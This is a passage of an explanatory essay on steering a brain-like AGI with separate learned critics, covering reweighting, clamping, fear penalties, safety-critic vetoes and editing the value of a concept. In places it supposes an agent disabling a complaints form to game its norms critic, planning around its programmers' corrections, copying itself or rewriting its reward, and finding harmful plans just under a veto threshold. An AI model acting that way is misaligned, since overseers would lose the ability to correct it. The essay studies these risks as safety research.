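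Some of the largest current agents with learned critics are robots. *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$* (Physical Intelligence, 2025) describes a robot controller built on a vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and written instructions into movements. The designers train a value function alongside the controller, starting from a model pretrained on images and text. They use the value function to calculate whether each action turned out better or worse than expected, and give the controller the result as an extra input. They can later set that input to request the better kind of action.

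This critic shapes the robot's behaviour, so it is not monitoring-only. It is also a single value function, so it has the limitation Byrnes described. An observer might see the predicted value fall without learning whether the robot had dropped a cup or a person had stepped in its way. Separate critics for spills, collisions and interruptions could show which had happened, if the engineers had a signal for each.

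*Physical AI* (2026), a review of robot training methods, describes the same approach of estimating advantages with a value function and then improving the controller. Engineers collect a batch of experience, update the controller, and test it on the physical robot before the next round. They could use the same tests to check a critic by comparing its forecasts with what the robot then did. According to the review, learned world models can also help predict risks, but they cannot replace measurements of physical outcomes because a controller may exploit the models' errors to get inflated estimates of its success.

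## Changing an agent's motives by reweighting its critics

If an AGI puts curiosity above norms, engineers could change its rewards, for example by doubling the penalty for breaking a norm. In *Multi-dimensional rewards for AGI interpretability and control*, Byrnes argues that this could take dangerously long to work, and that using separate critics would be much faster.

### How an old reward fades

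Byrnes imagines an alien who stops a person's brain from rewarding them for being admired by people they look up to. The person feels nothing when their friends laugh at their jokes. After a few such evenings they stop telling jokes, and later they may stop seeing those friends. They may also have watched football for years without realising that they took it up to fit in. They lose that habit last, because fitting in has to lose its appeal before thinking of themselves as a football fan does.

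The temporal-difference rule produces the same delay. Suppose an agent passes through states A, B, C and D in turn and gets a reward of 10 on leaving D. For simplicity, let the discount factor and the learning rate both be 1. The trained critic values all four states at 10. Then the engineers delete the reward. On the next run, the errors at A, B and C are zero, because the state after each of them still has a value of 10. Only D produces an error, 0 + 0 − 10 = −10. The next three runs correct C, B and A in turn.

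| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| After 1 run | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| After 2 runs | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| After 3 runs | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After 4 runs | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

After three runs without a reward, A is as attractive as before. With a learning rate of 0.5, A takes seven runs to lose half its value and twelve to fall below 1. In a brain-like AGI, long-lasting ideas like "I'm getting lunch" would speed this up, since one disappointment could correct the value estimates for everything the idea covers. That wouldn't help with watching football and being admired, because no single idea connects them.

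Byrnes would be surprised if anyone could train an early AGI in less than a year, so he rules out retraining from scratch. If engineers changed the reward for safety reasons, they would have to wait while the AGI kept acting on its old motives.

A commenter on Byrnes's post objected that only model-free agents, which learn values without predicting what their actions lead to, adapt this slowly. A model-based agent would foresee that admiration no longer brings reward and change its plans at once. Psychologists test for this difference by changing the reward at the end of a maze and seeing whether a mouse must reach the end several times before it behaves differently. Byrnes replied that "model-free" and "model-based" each cover many different algorithms.

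The commenter is right if the agent applies the new reward rule directly to the outcomes it imagines. If it scores them with learned critics, as in Byrnes's account, looking ahead helps only when the agent imagines a state whose value has already changed. After one run, an agent at A that imagined the whole route to D would find a value of 0 there, but one that imagined only as far as C would still expect 10.

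### Changing the weights

Separate critics make it possible to change the total without waiting for any of them to learn. With three critics, the system can calculate the total value as

$$V = w_1V_1 + w_2V_2 + w_3V_3$$

where each weight $w$ sets how much a critic counts. The critics are learned, but the engineers wrote this formula, so they can read it and change the weights whenever they like. Byrnes calls this "real-time steering", and compares it to steering a car, whose wheels have to respond as soon as the driver turns the steering wheel.

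In the chain above, suppose the value of 10 came from a critic for admiration. If the engineers set that critic's weight to 0, then even before the agent takes another step, the critic stops contributing to the value of all four states. It still predicts 10, so people can keep reading it and can undo the change by setting the weight back to 1. Deleting the reward for admiration instead would eventually have erased the prediction.

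The two plans from the previous section show how changing a critic's weight can reverse the agent's choice. Plan A scored 8 for curiosity, 1 for instruction-following and −3 for norms, while plan B scored 2, 3 and 0.

| | Plan A | Plan B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weights 1 | 8 + 1 − 3 = 6 | 2 + 3 + 0 = 5 | A |
| Norms weight 2 | 8 + 1 − 6 = 3 | 2 + 3 + 0 = 5 | B |
| Curiosity weight 0.5 | 4 + 1 − 3 = 2 | 1 + 3 + 0 = 4 | B |

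The choice changes once the norms weight exceeds 4/3. Only the ratios between the weights matter, since doubling all three would leave A ahead by 12 to 10.

Doubling the norms weight also affects other plans, including useful ones that carry a slight risk of a breach. It has no effect on a plan whose breach the norms critic fails to predict. A plan C with scores of 9, 0 and 0 would win at any norms weight, even if it broke a serious norm. Reweighting therefore depends on the same predictions as monitoring, so a gap in the norms critic's training would undermine both.

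Engineers would also need to know which weights affect decisions. MacGlashan, Archer and Devlic (2022) introduce a measure of how much each part of the reward influences an agent's choices in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*. They adapted soft actor-critic, a common training method, to learn a separate value for each part, and report that the adapted version performed about as well as the original. This supports Byrnes's expectation that the split would have little downside, though their agents were far simpler than an AGI.

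Byrnes thinks brains already reweight their critics. A hungry person finds the thought of cake attractive, while a very nauseous one finds even planning to eat it unpleasant, without learning anything new about cake. He would interpret the salt-deprived animals mentioned earlier similarly.

### Requiring every critic to approve

Byrnes suggests that the system could take the minimum of the critics' scores instead of a weighted sum, so that it acts only if every critic approves. Plan A would then score −3 and plan B would score 0. This prevents curiosity from making up for a breach of norms, which a weighted sum allows if the curiosity score is high enough.

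The rule causes problems even in this small example. If the norms critic can only predict penalties, its best possible output is 0, so no plan can score above 0. An AGI that carried out only plans with positive valence would then do nothing. To avoid this, the engineers would have to choose an acceptable level for each critic and measure its score from there. The rule also discards every score except the lowest, so plans B and C tie at 0 although their other scores differ. And each critic the engineers add could block a good plan by mistake.

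The minimum also might not stop a plan that includes a breach. A critic's value covers all the rewards predicted to follow, so if the norms critic were also trained on rewards for making amends, it could score a breach of −3 followed by amends worth 3 as 0. To prevent this, the engineers could train a critic on breaches alone.

*Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) applies a similar rule to language models. It uses a separate value function for each objective to estimate how good the finished response will be, given the text so far. It then chooses each new stretch of text by a max-min rule, to make the worst result as good as possible. A softer rule could square each predicted loss, so plan A's −3 would become −9 and its total 0. Large losses would then be much harder to outweigh, but small ones would not block a plan.

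### Habits and old proposals

In Byrnes's scheme, changing the weights immediately changes how the system judges a plan, but the planner keeps proposing what it learned to propose in earlier training. In the alien example, the person would still think of jokes and might sometimes tell one out of habit, but the idea would no longer appeal to them once they considered it. The planner would adapt over time if the engineers also applied the new weights to the errors that train it. Otherwise, it would keep learning from the old mixture of rewards.

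Byrnes thinks the method could probably still be an effective part of a system for controlling an AGI, though he expects it to help only at the margin. He thinks AGIs are dangerous mainly when they come up with clever plans that their programmers had not thought of, and such planning would almost certainly use the critics. This is plausible for a new plan, but an AGI that had practised a harmful routine for months might carry it out with little deliberation. The AGI can also choose only among the plans it considers. If its planner has spent a year learning to satisfy curiosity, it may not propose the best plan under the new weights, and the AGI would then choose the least bad of a poor selection.

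### Forecasts that assume the old behaviour

Reweighting may also make the critics' forecasts inaccurate. Each critic learns what tends to follow from an action given how the agent usually behaves afterwards, and the agent may behave differently once the weights change.

Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, worked out the mathematics of this situation. They write the reward at each step as $r = \phi^{\top}w$. Here $\phi$ is a list of features, such as whether the agent has just picked up a certain kind of object, and $w$ lists what each feature is worth. They compare a change in $w$ to an animal becoming hungry or thirsty. Since the weights are the same at every step, they can be taken outside the sum of future rewards, which gives

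$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \psi^{\pi}(s,a)^{\top}w$$

The Q-value $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the expected discounted total reward when an agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows the policy $\pi$, a fixed way of behaving. The successor features $\psi^{\pi}(s,a)$ are the expected discounted totals of each feature. Each entry in $\psi^{\pi}$ is in effect one of Byrnes's critics, and $Q^{\pi}$ is their sum weighted by $w$. Recomputing the sum with a new $w$ gives the exact value of the old policy under the new weights, but the entries in $\psi^{\pi}$ are still forecasts for the old policy.

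Suppose an AGI is in the corridor outside the room with the open diary. It usually goes in and reads the diary, which is worth 12 for curiosity and −2 for norms. It could instead tidy the desk in that room, worth 8 for instruction-following, or wash up in the kitchen, worth 5. The engineers raise the norms weight from 1 to 5. Ignoring discounting, entering the room now scores 12 − 10 = 2, because the critics predict that the AGI will read the diary once inside. The AGI goes to the kitchen instead, which is better than reading the diary but worse than tidying the desk. Since it now avoids the room, it may not discover this mistake from experience. It would avoid the mistake if its planner proposed "go in and tidy the desk" as a single plan, because the critics would then have less of the future to predict.

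Barreto and colleagues' remedy is to store the successor features of several policies. For each action the system calculates the value under every stored policy and uses the highest, a rule they call generalised policy improvement:

$$\pi(s) \in \operatorname*{argmax}_a \max_i \psi^{\pi_i}(s,a)^{\top}w$$

If the engineers had kept the critics as they were at a stage of training when the AGI always tidied the desk, those critics would assign entering the room a value of 8. The AGI would then go in and tidy up.

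Their first theorem guarantees that the resulting behaviour is at least as good as every stored policy, minus an allowance of $2\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$, where $\epsilon$ is the largest error in the value estimates. If the system has stored only one policy, the theorem promises just that reweighting will be no worse than carrying on as before, judged by the new weights. The second theorem compares the behaviour with the best possible for the new weights. If each stored policy is the best one for some earlier weights $w_j$, then

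$$\text{loss} \le \frac{2}{1-\gamma}\left(\phi_{\max}\min_j \lVert w - w_j\rVert + \epsilon\right)$$

where $\phi_{\max}$ is the greatest length the list of features can have, treated as a vector. The loss is therefore small if the new weights are close to some that the agent has already trained with. Take $\gamma = 0.9$, $\phi_{\max} = 1$, perfect forecasts, and one stored policy for three weights of 1. Raising the norms weight to 1.1 limits the loss to 2. Doubling it gives a limit of 20, which is a weak promise, since the highest total the agent could conceivably earn is about 24.5. The actual loss might be far smaller, but the theorem gives no assurance of it for the large, sudden changes that an emergency might require.

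Researchers tested the method on an agent that moved through four rooms, collecting or avoiding three classes of object on its way to a goal. Every 20,000 steps, they started a new task by changing what each class was worth, for 250 tasks in total. The agent's average return was more than double that of an earlier method for reusing old policies, which earned about twice as much as ordinary Q-learning. The agent also learned new successor features for each task, so its score reflects both reweighting and further training.

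Some versions of the agent learned their own features from the first 20 tasks. They seemed to reach good performance faster than the version whose features matched the rewards exactly, possibly because the learned features were active almost everywhere and so gave more frequent feedback. This could be a problem for oversight, since features that help an agent learn need not mean anything to people. If engineers let an AGI choose its own features, it might learn faster, but they might no longer be able to tell which weight stands for norms.

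A second experiment is closer to pure reweighting. A simulated arm with two joints had to reach 12 targets but trained on only four. Its features were the negative distances to all 12. As it learned each training task, it also improved on the others, including the eight it never practised, because its critics had been predicting the distances to those eight targets all along. Similarly, an AGI would need a norms critic throughout training for a later increase in that critic's weight to have much effect.

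Later researchers have tried to make the forecasts change along with the weights. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes *universal* successor features, which take the weights as an extra input. The agent trains a family of policies, each to maximise value for its own weights, and if training succeeds, each policy is approximately the best for those weights. In the diary example, the network would then forecast tidying when the norms weight was 5 and reading when it was 1. *Robust Successor Features* (2026) builds on the same idea, which lets forecasts generalise to policies the agent has not stored. Training the policies this way loses some of the simplicity of Byrnes's proposal, in which a single planner learns from the total.

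The weights can be learned from examples. According to *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* (2026), such methods can often find a near-optimal policy for a new task by solving a simple regression problem. In an AGI, people might score a sample of situations and let the system find the weights that best reproduce their scores. But *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the method covers only tasks that some combination of the features can express. For example, if none of an AGI's critics predicts anything related to fear, no setting of the weights will make it avoid frightening people.

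### The single-objective objection

Byrnes once argued to a group of researchers who work on agents with several objectives that an agent with a list of values $V$ and a rule $S$ for combining them is an ordinary agent with one complicated objective, $S(V)$. One of the researchers replied that their system learns each value separately and combines them only when it chooses an action.

The objection is partly right as long as the rule for combining the critics stays fixed. With a weighted sum, as with the plain sum earlier, a single critic trained on the total would lead to nearly the same choices. A single critic could not learn the minimum in the usual way, though, because the lowest of several long-run values is not generally the sum of any series of single rewards.

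Byrnes argues for separate values because, unlike a single total, they let people inspect the parts and change the rule for combining them while the system is running. A critic trained on the total with a norms weight of 1 contains no record of how much of its output came from norms, so engineers could not recalculate that output for a weight of 2.

The second of these advantages does not require separate outputs. A universal value function, a single network that takes the weights as an input and returns one total, could respond to a new weight immediately. An engineer could also recover each part of the total by raising its weight slightly and seeing how much the total changed. For plan A, raising the norms weight by 0.1 would lower the total by 0.3, so the norms part is −3. This works only if the network is accurate for small changes in the weights, and training still requires separate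 reward signals. Separate critics give the same information directly, and people can check each critic's predictions against what happens.

### Rewards that users adjust

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, propose changing the reward instead. David Silver worked on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton is a pioneer of reinforcement learning who helped develop Horde. They expect the most capable future agents to learn mainly from long streams of their own experience, with rewards based on measurable signals such as heart rate, exam results or carbon dioxide levels.

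To let users direct such an agent, Silver and Sutton suggest making the reward function a neural network that selects and combines signals according to the user's goal. If someone asks to get fitter, the network might combine their heart rate, hours of sleep and number of steps. The system would also adjust the combination based on how satisfied users said they were. Silver and Sutton describe this as optimisation at two levels, with user feedback as the upper goal and the measured signals as the lower one. They argue that people could then correct a bad reward by trial and error. For example, an agent told to make paperclips could receive a different reward once people showed concern, long before it used up the Earth's resources. They acknowledge that nothing guarantees perfect alignment, and that people have fewer chances to intervene when agents act on their own for long periods.

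Their reward is a single number, so the slow unwinding described above would apply. After users objected, the agent's critic would still value many plans according to the old combination of signals. Engineers could reduce this delay by giving the agent a separate critic for each signal and letting user feedback set the critics' weights.

In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), Byrnes agrees that powerful AI will probably be of this kind but thinks the plan for controlling it would fail. An agent rewarded for a user's step count could attach the tracker to a paint shaker or force the user to exercise. If the reward includes the user's feedback, the agent could force the user to give good feedback. Byrnes tentatively interprets the two-level scheme as a small learning system that sets the coefficients on perhaps 100 signals. He argues that a sophisticated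 way of choosing among combinations of those signals does not help if every combination would make a powerful agent dangerous.

He also argues that corrections may come too late. An agent judges its plans with its learned critic, and the reward corrects the critic only after the agent has acted. That correction is no use if the plan was to copy itself to another computer or rewrite its own reward function. He compares this to people who avoid an addictive drug because they expect to regret taking it, even though it would be rewarding. Some take medication that blocks the drug's effect, which in a sense edits their own reward. He expects a sufficiently capable agent to anticipate its programmers' corrections and plan around them.

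Byrnes supports the claim that every combination is dangerous by generalising from examples and challenging others to write down a reward he cannot find a way to game. In a podcast that Byrnes quotes, Silver does not claim to have the answers and says that making such a system safe will take an enormous amount of research. They differ most over whether people would notice a problem in time. Separate critics might help, because people could see a predicted breach before the agent acted and immediately raise the weight on the norms critic.

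But the argument about combinations also applies to Byrnes's weights. Suppose the norms critic learned from the number of complaints people submit. A useful plan that would draw two complaints scores −2, and a plan to disable the complaints form scores 0. Doubling the norms weight widens the gap from 2 to 4, which makes disabling the form more attractive relative to the useful plan.

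## Clamping a critic's output and editing the value of a concept

Reweighting changes how much a prediction counts but not the prediction itself. Engineers could also intervene more directly. They could clamp the norms critic, which means holding its output at a chosen number whatever the plan. They could leave its output unchanged and use it as a veto, rejecting every plan that scores below a threshold. A threshold of −2, for example, would rule out Plan A, which scored −3 for norms. Or they could edit the critic's learned parameters so that from then on it gives a concept, such as reading someone's diary, a value they have chosen.

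### Holding an output at a number

Clamping the norms critic at the same value for every plan removes it from the choice, just as a weight of 0 would, so the clamped value doesn't set how much an AGI cares about norms. If the engineers hold the critic at −10, plan A scores 8 + 1 − 10 = −1 and plan B scores 2 + 3 − 10 = −5. Plan A stays ahead, and its lead grows from 1 to 4. The lead would also be 4 with the critic held at 0 or 10, because the clamp adds the same number to both scores.

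The number the critic is clamped to does affect whether the AGI acts at all. With the norms critic at −10, both plans have a negative total, so the AGI would drop them. With the critic at 10, it might carry out plans it would otherwise have dropped.

Clamping the overall value at a very high number would do the most damage. Every thought would get the same excellent score, so the planner's first idea would persist and begin to direct the AGI's movements, however bad it was. The planner would also stop learning about consequences. If the value is 100 everywhere and the discount factor is 0.9, the temporal-difference error after every step is

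$$\delta = r + 0.9 \times 100 - 100 = r - 10$$

Only the immediate reward $r$ varies. An action that ruins the next day's work produces the same error as one that makes that work possible, if their immediate rewards are equal. A planner trained on these errors would learn to pursue immediate reward.

To discourage particular behaviour, the engineers would have to switch the clamp on only in particular situations.

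### Where the clamp acts

Suppose a critic has learned that a server room is worth 10. With a discount factor of 0.9 and no rewards on the way, the corridor leading to it is worth 9 and the lobby before that is worth 8.1. The engineers want to keep the agent out, so they clamp the critic's output at −10 whenever the agent enters the room or considers entering it.

The system uses the critic's output both to compare plans and to calculate learning targets for earlier states. If the clamp applies to both uses, the corridor's target becomes 0.9 × (−10) = −9. As the agent revisits the corridor, or learns from records of earlier visits, the corridor's value falls towards −9. The lobby's value then falls towards 0.9 × (−9) = −8.1. If the clamp applies only to comparing plans, the critic keeps learning from its unclamped estimate of 10.

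| | Lobby | Corridor | Server room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the clamp | 8.1 | 9 | 10 |
| Clamp covers learning and plan choice | −8.1 | −9 | −10 |
| Clamp covers plan choice only | 8.1 | 9 | 10 for learning, −10 for plan choice |

A clamp that spreads like this turns the agent back long before it reaches the door, but it may also keep the agent away from harmless places. If the corridor also leads to a canteen, an agent that already avoids the lobby may never make the visits that would teach it the corridor is worth entering. This avoidance also makes the clamp hard to undo. When the engineers remove it, the agent still values the corridor at −9, and only new visits can correct that.

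A clamp on plan choice alone stops working as soon as the engineers remove it, and they can still read the critic's real prediction while the clamp is on. The −10 does not spread, but the clamp still affects learning by changing where the agent goes. If the agent repeatedly turns back at the door, it learns that the corridor leads to nothing, and the values of the corridor and lobby fade towards 0.

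*Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes a related point about filters that correct a robot's actions. A critic trained on the actions the robot carried out estimates the value of the corrected behaviour. If the training data instead record the actions the robot proposed, they pair those actions with the results of the corrected ones. For example, if the agent proposes entering the server room and the filter sends it back to the lobby, the data would wrongly show that entering the server room leads safely to the lobby.

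The place of the clamp would matter even more in the loop that Byrnes proposes for the brain, because the Steering Subsystem sometimes returns the critic's own output as its training signal. If engineers clamped the output on its way to the Steering Subsystem, the −10 would return as if it were correct. The critic would learn to produce −10 in that context and would keep doing so after they removed the clamp, until some ground truth contradicted it. They could avoid this by clamping only a copy of the output that goes to plan selection. Stimulating an animal's amygdala, which the next section discusses, raises the same question of whether the artificial signal also causes learning.

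### Fear as a penalty

Engineers sometimes want a warning to spread. In *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016) built one into the training of agents that kept repeating fatal mistakes. These agents were deep Q-networks, which are neural networks that estimate the value of each available action. Once such an agent has learned to avoid a catastrophe, its recent experience no longer includes any, so further training gradually erases what it learned and it makes the mistake again. A large penalty doesn't solve this, because the agent forgets the penalty too.

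The researchers showed the problem in Adventure Seeker, a simple game in which a player moves left or right on a hill. The reward at each step is the player's position, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top, but a player who goes past the top falls off and the game ends. A deep Q-network quickly learned to stay on the hill. With more training, it began to move right from every position.

Their remedy was a second network, the fear model, which predicts the probability $F$ that a state will lead to a catastrophe within a set number of steps, called the fear radius. The system keeps one store of states that came shortly before a catastrophe and another of safe states, and trains the fear model on equal numbers from each. The danger states therefore remain in its training even when catastrophes have become rare. The main network then learns from the target

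$$y = r + \max_{a'} Q(s', a') - \lambda F(s')$$

where the fear factor $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. In Adventure Seeker, $\lambda$ was 40, so a 25 per cent chance of imminent catastrophe lowered the target by 10. Because the penalty is part of the target, it spreads to earlier states, as a clamp does when it covers learning.

With a fear radius of 5 steps, every agent that had a fear model stopped falling off the hill within 14 runs. The same radius was too short for Cart-Pole, in which an agent balances a pole on a moving cart. On bad runs, the fear model gave a warning only in the last five moves, when the agent could no longer keep the pole up, so the researchers widened the radius to 20. On better runs, the model often gave probabilities between 0.1 and 0.5, and the researchers suspect that such gradual warnings teach the agent more than a sudden alarm.

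Lipton and colleagues also tested their method on three Atari games, counting each lost life as a catastrophe and using a radius of 5 and a fear factor of 0.5. The agents with fear models scored higher in all three games, and in Asteroids they also lost fewer lives. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, the ordinary agent never scored within the time allowed, while the agent with a fear model learned quickly. In Seaquest, an underwater shooting game, the fear model raised the score without reducing deaths. Lipton and colleagues suggest that the game may strongly reward trading lives for points. A fear penalty still allows such trades when the points gained outweigh it.

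They proved a limit on how much reward an agent can lose because of the penalty. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, the fear model is accurate, and the best behaviour is in danger states for at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of the time. An agent that learns the best behaviour under the penalty then loses at most $\lambda\epsilon$ in average reward per step, where $\lambda$ is the fear factor. If $\epsilon$ is 1 per cent, a fear factor of 0.5 lowers average reward by at most 0.005, but a factor of 40 could lower it by up to 0.4, out of a maximum of 1. A heavy penalty is therefore guaranteed to lose little reward only if good behaviour rarely comes near danger.

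Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, tried a version inspired by how the amygdala helps young animals learn fear from their parents. They gave a network 38 short sequences of approaching a danger and 38 safe ones. The agent then got a penalty whenever its recent steps resembled the dangerous sequences closely enough to pass a threshold. They tested it in Sidewalk, a simulated environment where the agent can die without any signal that death is bad.

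| Design | Average episode length (maximum 150 steps) |
|---|---|
| No fear | 115 |
| Fear, threshold 0.25 | 129 |
| Fear, threshold 0.60 | 135 |
| Fear, threshold 0.95 | 108 |
| Earlier design, with a penalty in every state | 61 |

The agents survived longer at the low and middle thresholds, but their average reward for reaching the goal was about 0.001 or less at every threshold in the table, compared with 0.77 for a method that started from an expert's behaviour. The researchers compare the low threshold to an anxiety disorder, in which people treat too many things as threats. In the earlier design, every extra step brought a small penalty, so the agent did best by dying quickly. If engineers gave an AGI a negative value in every situation, it might have a similar incentive to end its own operation. The evidence is thin, though, because the study covers one environment and five runs.

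### Safety critics with a veto

A veto stops the agent from trading danger for reward. If the engineers reject every plan that scores below −2 for norms, plan A fails however much it would satisfy curiosity. The system ranks the remaining plans by their totals, so plans B and C, which tied under the minimum rule, would score 5 and 9. Plan C would still win, because the norms critic fails to predict its breach.

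Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, trained a safety critic of this kind for simulated robots. It estimates the probability that an action will eventually lead to a failure, such as a fall. The designers only have to recognise a failure once it has happened, and the critic learns which situations tend to come before one. It does so with a version of the temporal-difference rule:

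$$Q_{\text{safe}}(s,a) = I(s) + (1 - I(s))\,\gamma_{\text{safe}}\,\mathbb{E}\left[Q_{\text{safe}}(s',a')\right]$$

Here $I(s)$ is 1 if the state is a failure and 0 otherwise, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over what may happen next. The discount $\gamma_{\text{safe}}$ limits how far back a failure counts. With a discount of 0.9, an action that will certainly cause a failure one step later scores 0.9, and one that will certainly do so 29 steps later scores less than 0.05. If the threshold is 0.05, the system would allow the second action and would have to prevent the failure later, if it still could.

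To choose an action, the agent samples several candidates, discards those that score above the threshold and picks one of the rest, favouring those it was already likely to choose. If no candidate passes, it takes the one with the lowest score. In the experiments, such actions typically steadied the robot but limited the reward it could earn in the rest of the episode.

The critic needs examples of failures to learn about them, so the researchers first trained it on an easier task where failures did no harm, then moved the robot to a harder task with the veto in force. The critic's rating of an action also depends on what the robot does afterwards, so they trained it on behaviour that was already subject to the veto. If it had learned from everything the robot had done, including its reckless early attempts, it would have rated cautious actions as dangerous because of the reckless ones that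 followed them.

They tested the method on three tasks:

- In a navigation task with random disturbances, the direct route to the goal was a narrow bridge between two lava pits. During learning, the agent fell in only 1 per cent of the time. With a threshold of 0.05 it took the long way round, and with a threshold of 0.2 it went straight between the pits.
- A four-legged robot that had practised running at 0.3 metres per second had to learn to run at 0.4. It fell about 5 per cent of the time while learning, and a robot without a safety critic fell about three times as often.
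- A robot hand had to turn a cube further than it had in practice. It dropped the cube less often than with any other method, but a hand without a safety critic performed the task better. The researchers found that the veto could be too cautious here.

Srinivasan and colleagues also trained the agent to propose actions the critic was likely to accept, so these results do not come from the veto alone. They prove that the method keeps the risk of failure below the threshold, but the proof assumes that the critic's estimates are exact, that its training covers every situation the agent meets later, and that every safe state offers a safe action. A brain-like AGI would probably break the second assumption, because it would think of plans that the critic's training had not covered. It might also find harmful plans that score just below the threshold, a problem covered in a later section.

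### When no action is safe

A robot that someone pushes hard enough will fall whatever it does. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, designed a safety filter that also works in such cases. Their critic predicts the worst harm at any point in the future, assuming that the robot does its best to avoid harm after the current action:

$$Q_h(s,a) = \max\left\{h(s),\ \min_{a'} Q_h(s',a')\right\}$$

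The function $h(s)$ measures harm and is positive when a state is unsafe, for example when part of the robot enters the space around a person. Because the critic predicts only the harm at the worst moment, good behaviour afterwards cannot lower the score. If a norms critic were built this way, later amends would not cancel a breach.

An action passes if $Q_h + \delta \le 0$, where $\delta$ is a safety margin. A network called the filter takes the action that the robot's main controller proposes and changes it as little as possible to make it pass. In training, the filter learns to minimise

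$$\lVert a - a_{\text{proposed}} \rVert^2 + \lambda \max\{0,\ Q_h(s,a) + \delta\}$$

The first term measures how far the filter has moved the action, and the second measures how far the action is from passing. During training, the researchers raise $\lambda$ to a large value so that safety comes first. If no action can pass, minimising the same formula gives an action with close to the lowest predicted harm, so the robot needs no separate emergency routine.

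The main controller learns from the task's reward alone, while the filter always corrects its actions. In a simulation of a humanoid robot with 29 degrees of freedom walking near a person, the method achieved a safety rate of 99.95 per cent and earned 97 per cent of the reward that the robot earned without the filter. When a strong push made a fall unavoidable, the robot gave up its balance and fell away from the person. The researchers also demonstrated the controller on a physical robot. They note that a learned critic provides a practical estimate of safety but no formal guarantee.

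*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proved that an agent can eventually perform as well with a filter that vetoes unsafe actions as without one, provided the filter doesn't block too many safe actions. On a standard set of simulated tasks, agents with a filter broke no safety rule during training and by the end performed as well as or better than agents without one. The robot hand's weaker performance may therefore have come from an inaccurate critic rather than from the veto itself.

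It is hard to train a critic to allow safe actions without also allowing dangerous ones, especially when it must predict far ahead. Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, trained a critic to predict whether a simulated four-legged robot would avoid failure over a set number of steps. A longer horizon helped with failures that build up slowly, as when a robot scuffs a foot and falls several steps later. But it made the critic harder to train, and the critic could become too cautious in unfamiliar conditions. To guard against overconfidence, they trained several critics and relied mostly on the most pessimistic one. They also kept a separate store of failures, much as Lipton and colleagues did, because a robot that rarely falls provides few new examples of failure to train on.

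*How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) describes another gap in a critic's experience. A critic that learns only from behaviour aimed at safety sees few of the actions that a task requires. In the paper's example, a robot that is trying only to be safe may never grasp a bag, so its critic hardly learns whether dragging the bag along a table is dangerous. To make the training more varied, Zhang and colleagues store experience from the robot's attempts at the task as well as from its safest behaviour. This problem would be harder to solve for an AGI, because its designers could not let it practise seizing control of its own servers the way they can let a simulated robot fall thousands of times.

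### The moon and the value of a concept

Vetoes can stop an AGI from doing certain things but cannot give it a goal. In 2023, Byrnes proposed a plan to give it one through value editing. He introduces the plan with a story in which someone you admire enormously says that the moon is the most wonderful thing there is, and the remark affects you so deeply that you become a moon enthusiast. You now like moon posters, moon trading cards and the idea of going to the moon. Your brain has changed the value it gives to the concept of the moon, although you have learned nothing new about it.

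To explain how one change can affect so many thoughts, Byrnes uses a simplified model in which a thought consists of several concepts and its valence is a weighted average of theirs:

$$V(\text{thought}) = \sum_i w_i v_i$$

Here $v_i$ is the valence of concept $i$, and $w_i$ is how prominent that concept is in the thought. Suppose the thought of a moon poster on a wall is 50 per cent moon, 30 per cent poster and 20 per cent wall. If posters have a valence of 1, and the moon and walls have a valence of 0, the thought's valence is 0.3. Raising the moon's valence to 10 raises the thought's valence to 5.3. It also raises the valence of every other thought about the moon, in proportion to the moon's share of that thought.

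This model alone would make the thought of a villain blowing up the moon attractive, since the moon is part of that thought too. Byrnes suggests that the thought has two stages, one with the moon and one without it, and that the brain responds to the change. A fall in value from 10 to 0 would then feel bad, much as it would produce a negative temporal-difference error. He says he is unsure of the details.

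Byrnes also admits that it makes little sense to call the moon good. Actions and states of the world can be good, because someone can carry out an action or bring about a state, but the moon is neither. Yet people constantly treat concepts as good or bad, and he thinks this ability is built into the brain's learning algorithm. He doesn't expect an intelligent mind to reason its way out of doing so. If you keep asking someone why they want something, they eventually reach something that simply seems good to them.

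A reader of Byrnes's post pointed him to a related experiment in which researchers at the AI company Anthropic amplified the activity pattern representing the Golden Gate Bridge in its language model, Claude. Claude then brought up the bridge in almost any answer, and even described itself as the bridge. This shows that changing one concept can have wide effects on a present-day system. But the researchers made the concept more active, whereas Byrnes wants to change how much an AGI values a concept when it is active.

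### Editing an AGI to value human flourishing

Byrnes's plan uses the concept of human flourishing, though he considers the best choice an open question. He wanted a concept with recognisable examples in the real world, so that the AGI could judge how well a situation matched it. The plan has five steps:

1. The engineers train the AGI until it understands the concept. If it has learned from a great deal of human language, it will have had to work out what people mean by the words.
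2. They find the activity in its world model that represents the concept. For instance, they could record which units become active when people in videos talk about human flourishing, then check that these units represent flourishing itself and not, say, people talking about it. A later section discusses how hard this is.
3. They edit the critic so that this activity produces a very high value.
4. They let the values of all other concepts gradually decay.
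5. They let the AGI learn new values for whatever helps it promote human flourishing.

Byrnes also considers setting all other values to zero at once. An AGI that could foresee everything would still recharge its battery, because it would see that it has to do so to help anyone. A real AGI could not work out every step from scratch, and might neglect its battery if the thought of recharging had no value.

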